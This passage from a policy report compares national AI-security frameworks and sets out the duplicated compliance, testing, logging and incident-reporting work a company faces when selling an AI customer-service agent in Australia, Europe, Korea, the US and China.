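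The American approach differs mainly in what it puts first. Trump's June order is meant to get powerful models to rural hospitals and local utilities, while Australia wants its agencies to patch their systems first. Australia's approach seems right for most agencies, because the attacks that CISA described in November relied on familiar weaknesses, and agencies benefit indirectly when software makers use stronger models to repair their own products. The argument is weaker for software that an agency wrote itself and for detecting attacks. The Medicare portal breach went unnoticed in Australia for 83 days, until OpenAI sent an e-mail, which is a good argument for the control on detecting attacks.

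Australia is equally careful about AI agents in cyber defence. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to monitor them in real time, log their actions and have a way to stop them.

### Five other national frameworks

Some governments treat security as one part of general AI regulation, while others, such as the UAE, have a separate text on it. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* sets minimum requirements covering governance, infrastructure, algorithms, safe operation, attacks on AI, and monitoring and response.

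| Country | Lead body | Main text | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency | *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) | No |
| Japan | AI Strategic Headquarters, in the Cabinet | AI Promotion Act (2025) | A law, but without penalties for companies |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Yes, though the ministry promised at least a year without fines |
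| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Cyber Security Council | *National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* | Sets "minimum" requirements; the council's summary mentions no penalties |

South Korea's act comes closest to the EU's. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing to identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life. But its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations is ten times the EU's, so this requirement would not apply to some models that are subject to extra duties in the EU.

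### What a company has to do twice

Suppose an American software company sells an AI customer-service agent to an Australian government department, an Irish council and a bank in Seoul, and now wants customers in China.

A company that sells an AI system to customers in several countries can reuse much of its security work. The frameworks broadly agree that the company should know what data and components went into its system, limit what the system can do, test it before release, monitor it afterwards and keep a person in charge of important decisions. The company can therefore show each customer the same inventory, data records and access rules. It will have to rearrange them to match each country's list, which takes time but requires no change to the product.

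The company needs a different product for China. It would probably build this version on a Chinese model, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. It could not use that model everywhere, because the United States already bans DeepSeek from defence work and two House committee chairs want a wider ban on Chinese models. The company would have to run its security tests on both models, since an attack that fails against one may work against the other.

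A model also has to give different answers to satisfy Chinese and American evaluators, and better engineering cannot remove that conflict. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, and it counted this against them. An American tester may therefore see a defect in the answers China's regulator expects, but a model that criticises the Communist Party freely cannot get on China's register.

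Requirements for keeping records can conflict even among allies. The Five Eyes agencies want detailed logs of everything an agent does, and the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. The Australian manual, however, calls for an application to delete a chat's prompts and outputs when the user deletes the chat. A company could log the agent's actions separately from the conversation, but if something in the chat led the agent to act, investigators won't have the text that explains why.

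The company also needs a separate incident-reporting plan for each market. Under rules in force since November 2025, many network operators in China have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, while the EU's code for the largest general-purpose models allows days. Four hours is too short to find out what an agent did, so the company will have to file the Chinese report first. That report may contain mistakes, which the company then has to correct in every other country where it files a report.
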